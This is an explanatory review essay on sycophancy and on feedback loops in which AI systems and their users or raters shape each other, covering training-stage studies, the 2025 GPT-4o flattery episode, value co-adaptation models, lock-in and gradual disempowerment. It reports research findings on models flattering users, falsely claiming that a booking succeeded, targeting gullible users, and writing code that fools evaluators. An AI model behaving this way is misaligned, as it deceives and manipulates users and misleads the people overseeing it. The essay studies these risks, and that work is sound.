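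*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reconciles some of the conflicting findings by separating following a claim in the prompt from giving in to a later objection. The researchers tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models trained only to predict text moved towards B, and they moved further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the researchers instead replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, but every model with later training gave in more often. That later training includes supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't prove that human ratings caused the difference.

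In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. In an older set from Anthropic, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects ratings in five countries to study how people's values differ. Often the user was right, so agreeing was correct.

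The exceptions involve invalid claims that users made about morality or their relationships. In these cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and people may well like flattery more when it is aimed at them, though the two datasets differ in other ways.

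Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on habits that won earlier models approval. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by "humans or existing models" (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). If raters' feedback taught an existing model to flatter, its successor could learn to flatter by imitating its answers, before any rater had seen the successor's own.

### When the people who rate are the people it talks to

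An AI in ordinary RLHF usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tactics that work on raters in general. Training on users' reactions removes this protection. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen by repeatedly training a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

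In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. The researchers designed just 2% of the users to be gullible and likely to reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving appropriate advice to the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

This is alarming, but it is mostly targeted sycophancy. The model identified the people who would reward encouragement and encouraged them. Another setting comes closer to the circularity objection. Users asked the AI to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and users gave bad ratings if the AI admitted it. The model learned to lie that it had made the booking. When the researchers filtered such conversations out of the training data, it learned instead to earn good ratings by talking people out of wanting the trip, for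 instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over as many as ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly further. The claim that months of conversation would strengthen the incentive therefore still rests on theory, such as the theorem about long horizons and real-time reward.

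A real example occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began reversing the update three days after completing the release.

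User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the new version of GPT-4o. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If 2% of them were as easy to exploit as the gullible users in the experiment, that would be ten million people.

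The episode shows that user feedback can reward flattery in a real product. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the flattery changed what users believed or valued, or whether any such change raised later ratings.

An AI can also shape what users want without flattering or deceiving them. Jo, De Simone and colleagues, in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, point out that people often start a task with only a vague goal and work out what they want as they go. Most training methods treat that goal as fixed but hidden. Suppose a student asks for an essay on school uniforms before she has decided what she thinks. She gets a polished case against them, adopts it, and rates the essay as just what she wanted. Her rating is sincere, but it reflects a view she got from the essay.

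### Does retraining reward changing the public?

In the public loop, a model can influence people without an incentive to do so. A chatbot released in March may make its users easier to please by September, and its successor may get higher ratings as a result. But the March model has already finished training, so it cannot receive a reward for those ratings.

Retraining can reward a system for changing people's minds if developers measure the right outcome over a long enough period. Carroll and colleagues explain that a system like YouTube's 2016 recommender could come to act like a long-term planner in this way. The company records what followed the current system's choices and updates its predictions, and the next system picks the videos with the best predictions. Alternating between updating predictions and choosing by them is a standard way to solve long-horizon problems in reinforcement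 learning. If videos that change people's tastes also keep them watching, the system comes to favour those videos.

Carroll and colleagues add that real predictions are imperfect, that real audiences keep changing, and that nobody has established how much this limits the effect.

One-off comparisons of chatbot answers don't contain this kind of long-run signal, so repeating them every year wouldn't have the same result, but release decisions might. OpenAI compares candidate models partly on users' ratings and "usage patterns". If a company ran such comparisons for months and kept the version people used most, it could end up selecting models that change their users, even if no single training run rewarded this. A trial of a few days would capture much less of this effect.

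### AI raters and automatic checks

AI judges are also open to pressure, so replacing human raters with them may not end the rater loop, even though engineers can reset the judge after every answer. Wu asked 15 models to choose between answers and then challenged their choices. When Wu calmly but falsely told the models that they had picked the other answer, nine of them almost always corrected the mistake. When Wu said that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Nobody argues with the judge like this in training, but an answer could itself include an argument.

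An AI judge's instructions can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour flattery. They trained a small model using judge instructions that emphasised these values, and again using instructions that played them down. Emphasising them made inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more common. That is a modest effect for values picked as the most likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions.

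Automatic checks remove more of the incentive to change people's minds. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what people believe, so an AI can't earn more reward from it by persuading them. Shapira and colleagues argue that if such a reward favours bad answers, the check is badly specified.

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, roughly what their human evaluators would have checked. The trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

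Automatic checks may not remove sycophancy that a model has already learned, either. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied had a final stage of training on checkable rewards, after their preference training. Sycophancy rose during that stage in five of the six comparisons, usually by a few points or less. The increase was larger in OLMo 3, which went from siding with users' opinions 82% of the time to 94%. The study doesn't explain why. Automatic checks also can't determine how the man with the climbing and pottery plans should spend his weekends.

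### What changes to training can fix

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. But if Yang and colleagues are right, the starting model is often the main problem, and this penalty would leave it as sycophantic as before. Someone also has to decide which beliefs are false, which is much harder for politics than for houseplants.

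*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't separate "better" from "more agreeable". Meta's comparison of datasets suggests that this is too pessimistic. More ratings of the same kind might not help, but the ratings in Community Alignment, which were collected from different people in a different way, show almost no overall preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't favor flattery when users need correcting.

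Developers could also clean up the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues scored each training dataset by how strongly it activated a pattern inside the model associated with sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets. A high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the sycophancy, but developers can use the scores to choose which datasets to check first.

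The results for user feedback are less encouraging. When Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, the therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour nearly as much, but it scored better on standard safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations helped more, but it also produced the model that talked people out of their trips. After its own failure, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. These should catch a model that flatters everybody, but may miss one that behaves badly with one user in fifty. It may be safer to treat a thumbs-down as a problem report for a person to investigate, and to leave it out of the reward.

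Wu suggests another approach, which is to have raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose. Nobody has shown how well this works for RLHF, but it addresses the rater loop, because an answer can't influence criteria that the rater wrote down before reading it. It doesn't address the public loop, because a rater who has used AI assistants for years may have picked up some of her criteria from them.

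## What happens when people and AI adapt to each other for years?

None of the experiments described so far followed real people for longer than about two months, and none retrained the AI on data from the people it had changed. For longer periods, researchers have to rely mostly on mathematical models and simulations. These can show which assumptions lead to which outcomes, but not what will happen.

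In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev and colleagues model a person and a personal assistant that keep adapting to each other. $V$ stands for the person's values and $M$ for the assistant's model of them. $E$ stands for the values that would serve the person best in their present social environment. In the paper these are points in a space with many dimensions, but one number each is enough to see how the model works. Leaving out the influence of friends and some random exploration, each step changes them as follows:

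$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha (M_t - V_t) + w (E_t - V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda (V_t - M_t)$$

The assistant learns about the person at rate $\lambda$, and the person learns from the environment at rate $w$. The assistant also pulls the person towards its picture of them at rate $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, this pull covers a tenth of the distance at each step.

Tomašev and colleagues define $\alpha$, or "alignment strength", as how consistently and convincingly the assistant acts on its model of the user. In their equations, however, $\alpha$ only moves the user. They accept in a footnote that it could be seen as a type of AI influence, which is a much clearer name. Their finding that stronger alignment does harm therefore means that stronger influence does harm.

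### Who moved?

Suppose a woman's caution about sharing her location is measured from 0, where she will share it with anyone, to 1, where she will share it with nobody. She is at 0, but her new assistant has wrongly put her at 1. It keeps switching off location sharing and explaining the risks, which makes her more cautious. Meanwhile, it slowly learns that she is less cautious than it estimated. In this example $w$ is zero, so she learns only from the assistant.

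Tomašev and colleagues do not work through this case, but the answer follows from their equations. The quantity $\lambda V + \alpha M$ never changes, because whatever a step adds through $V$ it takes away through $M$. So the two always meet at

$$\frac{\lambda V_0 + \alpha M_0}{\alpha + \lambda}$$

where $V_0$ and $M_0$ are the starting values. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, this gives:

| Influence $\alpha$ | Where they meet | Alignment gap after ten steps |
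|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.006 |

The gap eventually closes in every row, so a closed gap can't show who moved. In the first row the assistant corrects its mistake, while in the last the woman moves three quarters of the way towards the assistant. Until the gaps close, an auditor who measured only the gap would prefer the assistant that had changed her most.

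These meeting points depend on $w$ being exactly zero. If she learns anything from an unchanging environment, she and the assistant both end up at $E$, whatever $\alpha$ is. The assistant's mistake then only delays her arrival. So a critic who claims that AI influence must eventually determine people's values needs to explain why nothing else would keep influencing them.

### Falling behind a moving world

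Environments do change, and a person who is always catching up can stay behind. Suppose $E$ moves by 0.002 at each step, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $w$ is 0.05, which are the default settings in the paper's simulations. The person ends up following $E$ at a constant distance. If $v$ is the speed at which $E$ moves,

$$\text{user's lag} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v \qquad\qquad \text{alignment gap} = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

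| Influence $\alpha$ | User's lag behind $E$ | Assistant's lag behind $E$ | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The user in the last row is six times as far behind $E$ as the user in the first, but the alignment gap is the same. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the assistant's information is on average ten steps old. Once the user has settled into following $E$, she moves 0.002 a step regardless of $\alpha$, so the assistant stays 0.02 behind her.

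Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this setting any increase in $\alpha$ makes the total error larger, so the best assistant has no influence on its user. This is partly because the assistant in their model learns only from the user's past values and has no other information about the environment, so it can only hold her back. A real assistant may have information about a new law or a new kind of fraud before its user does, and an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. A fairer model would let $M$ learn from $E$ as well.

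On the other hand, the basic model may overstate how well people can see the world for themselves. In an extension, a share $\phi$ of what the user learns about the environment is instead the assistant's model of her. This strengthens the assistant's pull and weakens the environment's. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the user's lag is 0.08 if she sees the world directly, 0.18 if half of what she learns comes through the assistant, and 0.98 if nine tenths does. As $\phi$ approaches 1, the lag grows without limit.

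An assistant probably couldn't filter nine tenths of what someone learns about how to live, since people also learn from having colleagues, children and bills. But the lag grows so fast when the filtered share is high that it matters whether the true share is closer to a half or nine tenths, and we can't get that figure from the model.

### Shocks and trust traps

Values also have to adapt to sudden changes, such as a war or a new technology. To study these, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with values in 60 dimensions. They moved the environment by 0.8 in a random direction and counted the steps until the users' average utility, which measures fit with the environment, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when $\alpha$ was higher.

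In a separate simulation of 150 steps, the environment shifted by 1.5 at step 30. Users with $\alpha$ at 0.1 recovered quickly. Users with $\alpha$ at 0.5, whom the paper describes as trapped, remained very poorly matched to the environment but kept using their assistants.

A theorem in the paper's appendix implies that the effect of any single shock fades, so "trapped" is too strong. With the default settings, the equations imply that a user covers 90% of the distance to the new environment in about 45 steps if $\alpha$ is 0, 100 steps if it is 0.1 and 290 steps if it is 0.5. The simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, when a strongly influenced user ($\alpha = 0.5$) would still have had more than a third of the distance to go.

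How reassuring this is depends on the length of a step, which the model doesn't specify. If a step is a day, 290 steps is less than ten months, but if a step is a week, 290 steps is about five and a half years, and another shock may well arrive before people have recovered from the first.

The trap also involves trust. In the model, the probability that someone uses their assistant depends only on the alignment gap $d$:

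$$P(\text{use}) = e^{-\gamma d^2}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much a mismatch puts the user off. People therefore stop using an assistant that misunderstands them, but they keep using one that understands them perfectly and shares their outdated values. After a shock of 1.5, with $\gamma$ at its default of 5, the equations imply that use falls to about 70% for a user with $\alpha$ at 0.1. She is adapting, so she notices that the assistant has got her wrong. For a user with $\alpha$ at 0.5, use never falls below about 94%, because she has barely moved and the assistant still seems to know her well.

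Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding part of the gap. Tomašev and colleagues multiply $\gamma$ by $1 - s$, where $s$ is the degree of sycophancy. With a gap of 0.5, use of an honest assistant would fall to 29% of what it would be with no gap, compared with 88% for an assistant with $s$ at 0.9.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a loop in which trust leads to use, use leads to influence, and influence keeps the user close to the assistant. But their update rule leaves out the link from use to influence, because $\alpha$ stays the same however rarely someone uses the assistant. A user who had given it up would still move towards its picture of her. If influence fell as use fell, people who noticed a mismatch would escape the trap faster than the model predicts, so noticing it would matter more.

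### Would a faster assistant help?

An assistant that keeps up with its user as she changes pulls her back less toward how she used to be. In the simulations, recovery times rose sharply when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1, and raising $\lambda$ largely removed the problem. Similarly, in the drift example with $\alpha$ at 0.5, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the user's lag from 0.24 to 0.08. In the location-sharing example, an assistant that learns faster also corrects more of its mistake before its user comes to share it.

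Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth. For example, someone who says harsh things about her sister after a quarrel may not want her assistant to discard everything it had learned about the sisters' relationship by that evening.

They also propose adaptive alignment, in which $\alpha$ falls while the user is poorly adapted to the environment and rises again once she has adapted. In the simulation, reducing $\alpha$ alone was not enough, because the assistant's model stayed near the old values and pulled the user partway back to them when $\alpha$ rose again. Raising $\lambda$ while reducing $\alpha$ worked better.

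But an assistant could do this only if it knew how far the user was from $E$. If developers could measure which values suit someone's circumstances, they would have already solved a large part of the alignment problem. According to the paper, a real system would have to rely on proxy signals, but it doesn't specify which ones.

### What if the environment is wrong?

Everything so far treats $E$ as the right place to be. Tomašev and colleagues call the distance between $V$ and $E$ the "maladaptation gap", and people in the model get more utility the smaller it is. But values that help someone get on in a society can be terrible. Suppose a government starts rewarding people who inform on their neighbours. The user with a lag of 0.24 will take longer to become an informer than the user with a lag of 0.04, and most of us would say her assistant has helped her.

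The paper acknowledges this. It doesn't claim that $E$ is ethically right, notes that resisting social change can be a moral duty, and lists as a limitation that the model doesn't distinguish adaptive from harmful change. It even suggests that an assistant anchored to people's old values might help protect against the erosion of human rights.

The results show that an influential assistant which learns only from its user's past makes her change more slowly. Whether that is bad depends on whether everyone is changing for the better, so calling it harmful lock-in requires a moral judgement that the model doesn't supply. The recommendation to reduce $\alpha$ whenever users fall behind requires the same judgement, because an assistant that followed it would also reduce its influence on people when their society began to reward cruelty.

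There may not be one right $E$ for a society to head towards, either. *Societal and technological progress*, a 2025 paper by Leibo, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, questions whether rational discussion would bring everyone to the same values, and argues that culture evolves at least partly by other means. The model allows different communities to have different best values, but it gives each community exactly one set.

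The model also can't represent people becoming more extreme under an assistant's influence. $M$ is a running average of the user's past values, so it can't be more extreme than all of them. But if a chatbot builds on a mildly suspicious man's worries, he may become more suspicious than he has ever been. Tomašev and colleagues note that their linear equations leave out polarisation and backfire effects.

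### Populations can get stuck

Adding other people makes some of these effects stronger. If institutions respond to what people value, $E$ depends partly on $V$, and people who are slow to change also slow down their environment. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If outside forces such as new technology push $E$ forward at some speed, institutions follow the public at the same rate as individuals follow their environment, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, society changes at half that speed when $\alpha$ is 0, a third when it is 0.1 and a seventh when it is 0.5.

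Developers' principles can have a different effect, because they pull everyone towards the same point. In one example, two communities have their best values at +1 and −1, and everyone has an assistant that is partly committed to a neutral set of principles at 0. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, $w$ is 0.05, and the assistant follows the principles as closely as it follows its user, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. They lose half their difference even if they never speak to each other. Strong social influence between them would also bring them together without AI.

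Still, people in this model never become permanently stuck after a shock, because the environment keeps pulling on them with the same strength. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could get stuck. In its model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements and report their beliefs to an AI. The AI combines the reports and announces the result, which everyone treats as independent evidence even though it includes their own earlier report. This is like starting a rumour, hearing it back from a friend a week later and taking that as confirmation.

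Whether this matters depends on the number of people, $n$, and how far they and the AI trust each other. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight $a$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight $h$, where a weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if $n \times a \times h$ is at most 1, but the group is certain to miss it if the product is above 1.

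Above the threshold, the double counting makes everyone's confidence grow exponentially, while new measurements accumulate at a steady rate. New evidence therefore counts for less and less, and the group becomes very sure of whatever it happened to believe early on.

Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 people it requires only that both weights be above 0.1. But this assumes that the AI adds up people's beliefs as though each were separate evidence. If it averaged them instead, each of the 100 people would have a weight of 0.01, and $n \times a$ would be 1. Lock-in would then require $h$ above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues add in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. So lock-in by this route is far from inevitable, though people who know little about a subject might easily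 trust an AI more than themselves.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether a shrinking population is good for young people. Another copy played a trusted expert, though it had learned its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The result is suggestive, but one small language model played every role, and the simulated people had no other source of evidence.

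The paper's real-world data are harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models on a free website over a year. If the loop operates, people's messages should become less varied, especially after a company releases a version trained on newer human data. On moral, political and religious subjects, messages to GPT-4 became less varied, but messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo became more varied. Variety turned downward after all three version changes they could test. When they followed the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

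Qiu and colleagues say they are unsure why the drops occurred. The measure also covers which ideas came up in people's messages, and someone can ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them. The researchers recommend randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are well placed to run.

### What survives repeated selection

AI output can become narrower over the years even if nobody's values change. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) studies what happens when a company repeatedly picks the outputs it prefers from earlier models and trains the next model on them. The public then picks from the new model's output, by sharing it or voting for it, and these choices join the pool of data. The company and the public both select according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they usually, but not always, pick the higher-scoring option.

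Suppose the output is recipes. The company likes recipes that use a sponsor's ingredients, and the public likes quick ones. In the long run:

- If both sides have the same favourites, only those survive. A single shared favourite would drive out everything else.
- If their favourites overlap, only the overlap survives. The site ends up with quick recipes that use the sponsor's ingredients, and loses both the slow stews and the quick dishes that use other brands.
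- If their favourites don't overlap, the company's win. The public gets to choose only among sponsored recipes, and ends up with the quickest of them.

The company gets its way in the last case because the next model trains directly on what the company picked, while the public's choices only go back into the pool.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides have different favourites, no process of this kind can have all three of these desirable properties: it keeps some of what only one side likes best, it gives both sides equal influence, and its result doesn't depend on the starting data. Their theorem doesn't rule out other ways of choosing training data.

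The analysis makes the strong assumptions that each model reproduces its training data perfectly and that selected AI output eventually swamps the original human data. Earlier research that Falahati and colleagues cite found that models can avoid collapse if developers add new data to the old instead of replacing it. A steady supply of new human recipes would break the assumption that the human share of the data shrinks to nothing, although the company and the public would still filter the new recipes.

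The experiments support the theory only in simple settings. The more realistic of the two trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write sentences of a preferred length. When both sides wanted four words, the average length settled at four within ten rounds. The test of conflicting preferences is less informative because the paper gives the company's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another.

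Falahati and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay fixed, which is the assumption that matters most for the recursive alignment problem. They leave to future work the case where a model's output shapes the people who select the next round of data. If cooks who see only quick sponsored recipes come to prefer them, the second and third outcomes could turn into the first. The company and the public would then agree completely, and the recipe site would appear very well aligned in a survey.

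### When AI no longer needs to suit people

So far, people and AI have mostly grown more alike. Brendan Kelters, writing in *AI and Society* in 2026, predicts "systematic alignment decay", in which AI systems drift away from people's interests even if developers align each system at the start.

In this argument, behaviour evolves because AI systems and institutions that do well in their environment spread, and others copy what they do. According to Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation*, Kelters holds that selection maintains genuine kindness towards another party only if that party is kin, can offer something in return or can pose a threat. AI systems aren't our kin, and our power to reward or threaten them shrinks as they take over more of the economy.

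Suppose a bank's assistant is patient with a confused pensioner because customers who get bad service move their money elsewhere. If most of the bank's business later comes from other companies' AI agents, patience with pensioners earns the bank almost nothing, and dropping it saves money. This can happen without anyone building a malicious system. Kelters concludes that we should have as little AI as possible, since we can't tell in advance how much is too much.

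*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this kind of argument. It argues that selfishness comes from competing for resources under natural selection, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. On this view, selection makes AI submissive and sycophantic, and the real danger is that it will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make those beliefs more extreme.

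The reply describes today's chatbots better than Kelters does. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is hard to explain if users' approval had stopped shaping the system. But the reply holds only while people do the selecting. Dogs have stayed friendly to us without being our relatives because we largely decide which dogs breed, and Kelters worries that we will lose that control over AI. Both predictions could come true, with sycophancy first and indifference later. Kelters's argument gives no timetable, and its conclusion that all tolerable futures require less AI is much stronger than its premise that human influence tends to fall. Laws that make banks serve pensioners properly are also a selection pressure. Kelters expects institutions to decay in the same way, but that would require a separate failure, in which voters lose influence over governments as customers lose it over banks.

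*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, combines the two kinds of drift. It argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power. Its argument about culture is the closest to the circularity objection. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an idea that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to die out. If AI systems increasingly write the stories, choose who sees them and discuss them with people, ideas could spread because they suit AI systems, regardless of their effect on people. People would then judge their culture by standards they had absorbed from it.

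The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counters that if people still have most of the money, they will decide which culture sells. People whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose things that help them flourish would do well, and others would copy them. The post doesn't present this argument as conclusive, and it sets aside the possibility that the AI itself is misaligned.

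This is a sensible account of how cultures have often corrected themselves, but such correction depends on people recognising who is flourishing. The woman walking round a car park at eleven at night to reach her step target looks like a success to anyone who has adopted the same target. Correction is also easier if some people have escaped the influence, because others can then see the difference. If nearly everyone uses similar assistants, there may be few such people to copy.

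The claim that people will keep most of the money is also open to doubt. An AI can do exactly what the company running it wants, and the company may have little reason to care about anyone who is not a customer or shareholder.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes another criticism, which is that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their power. If this loss damaged the institutions that pay for chips and power stations, progress could stall and people might regain some influence. But it is equally possible that AI systems would by then be running the power stations themselves.

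*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. This is the main advantage of gradual disempowerment over a sudden takeover. But people would have to track how far users fall behind the world, not just how well assistants match their users. In the drift example, a test of how well the assistant matched its user gave 0.02 whether she was 0.04 or 0.24 behind the world.

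## Does the loop make alignment incoherent?

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the assistant keeps changing the user's values, but they are a definite set of numbers at every step. Anyone who thinks that an AI's influence on people leaves it with no definite values to align with has to explain why real people differ from the user in this model.

### Two kinds of circle

Suppose a company defined an aligned AI as one that gives people what they want, and defined what people want as whatever an aligned AI gives them. Any AI could count as aligned, and no survey or experiment could determine whether it was, because the two definitions only refer to each other.

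The loop that worries critics runs through time. An assistant's drafts in March change an office worker's taste, and her taste in June affects how the next model writes. But if someone shows her two drafts on 1 June, she prefers one of them, and that preference is real whether her taste came from an assistant, her first boss or a head injury.

Developers can therefore make the target definite by measuring people's preferences on a particular date, even if AI has already changed those preferences. Wu's choice blindness experiment suggests that some preferences are too vague to measure this way, but many of them would be vague without AI too.

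Specifying a date helps less when an AI has yet to act and its action will determine which preferences exist on that date. Take the man whose assistant can make him love either climbing or pottery. All the facts about him are definite, including what he would want in June under each plan. But the assistant can't choose between the plans by following the instruction "give him what he will want in June". In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran call alignment "underdetermined" in such cases, because someone has to assume which of the changing preferences count.

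Alignment can be underdetermined without being incoherent. If both hobbies would suit the man equally well, the assistant can pick either, just as he could. But it can still choose wrongly, for instance by filling his weekends with something he would hate both before and after trying it.

Cases where a person's possible future selves disagree are harder, but people face them even without AI. A couple deciding whether to have a child may expect parenthood to change what they care about. Tomašev and colleagues mention two philosophers on such choices. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform the person who has them, and Richard Pettigrew proposes choosing by a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. Someone still has to set the weights, but we don't usually conclude from this that the couple's question is meaningless.

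### Aiming at a target that reacts

Economists once had a similar argument about forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 claim that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast that changes the economy need not invalidate itself.

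Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and some supporters stay home when the forecast is high. A forecast of 0% would be too low and a forecast of 100% too high. If the result changes without sudden jumps as the forecast rises, some forecast in between must equal the result it causes, so the pollster can publish that number and be right.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, extended this idea to machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer will default and therefore charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Let $\theta$ be the settings of a model and $D(\theta)$ the data that appear once the bank uses the model. The loss $\ell(Z; \theta)$ measures the model's error on a case $Z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over cases.

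A model is **performatively stable** if no other model would have a smaller average error on the data that this one produces:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the smallest average error when we judge each model on the data that it would itself produce:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

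A bank with a stable model can retrain it on fresh data and get the same model back. It is harder to tell whether a model is optimal, because that depends on how customers would have reacted to models the bank has never used.

In alignment, we can treat $\theta$ as an AI's picture of what people value, and $Z$ as what they value once the AI has acted on that picture. Suppose an assistant plans a town's meals and puts $\theta$ chillies in each dish. People come to like $a + \varepsilon\theta$ chillies, where $a$ is the number they would like without the assistant's influence and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly their taste follows what they eat. After each round, the developers measure how many chillies people now like and set $\theta$ to that number.

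| How people react | $a$ | $\varepsilon$ | Chillies in each round | Stable points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their taste moves half a chilli for every chilli served | 1 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 … | 2 |
| They always want one more than they get | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 … | none |
| They like whatever they get | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 … | every number |

In the first row, the target is definite. If the assistant serves two chillies, people want two. An assistant that started with 10 would go to 6, 4, 3 and on down towards 2, so the starting point doesn't affect the target. In general, the stable point is $a/(1-\varepsilon)$.

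In the second row, the assistant can never reach the target, because the target moves away as fast as the assistant approaches. In the third row, any target will do. Whether an assistant starts by serving no chillies or seven, it will always serve that number, and its customers will be perfectly satisfied. The man with the two hobbies is in much the same position as these customers.

The first row shows that a target can undergo what Großmann calls "performative target shift" and still be well defined. (He also has other reasons for calling alignment ill-defined, such as disagreement between people, and the chilli example doesn't answer those.)

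### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss changes smoothly, the loss curves upwards enough around its lowest point, and the data react weakly enough to changes in the model. The limit on how strongly the data can react depends on the shape of the loss. In the chilli example, with squared error as the loss, $\varepsilon$ must be below 1 so that each correction is smaller than the one before.

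If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, people do the opposite of what the model predicts. The outcome is 0 if the model predicts a half or more and 1 if it predicts less, so retraining flips between 0 and 1 forever. There is no stable point, but the optimal prediction is exactly a half, which has a smaller error than any other.

The second row of the table also assumes that the number of chillies has no limit. If a dish could hold only ten, the assistant would increase the number to ten and stay there, while people kept wanting eleven. This is formally a stable point, since ten is the closest the assistant can get, but nobody in the town would think the assistant had succeeded.

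Perdomo (2025) goes further in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showing that as long as outcomes stay within limits, it is always possible to find predictions that are accurate on average, however people react to them. The predictor may have to randomise. In the example where people confound the model, it could choose at random between a half and very slightly less. The average prediction and the average outcome would then both be about a half.

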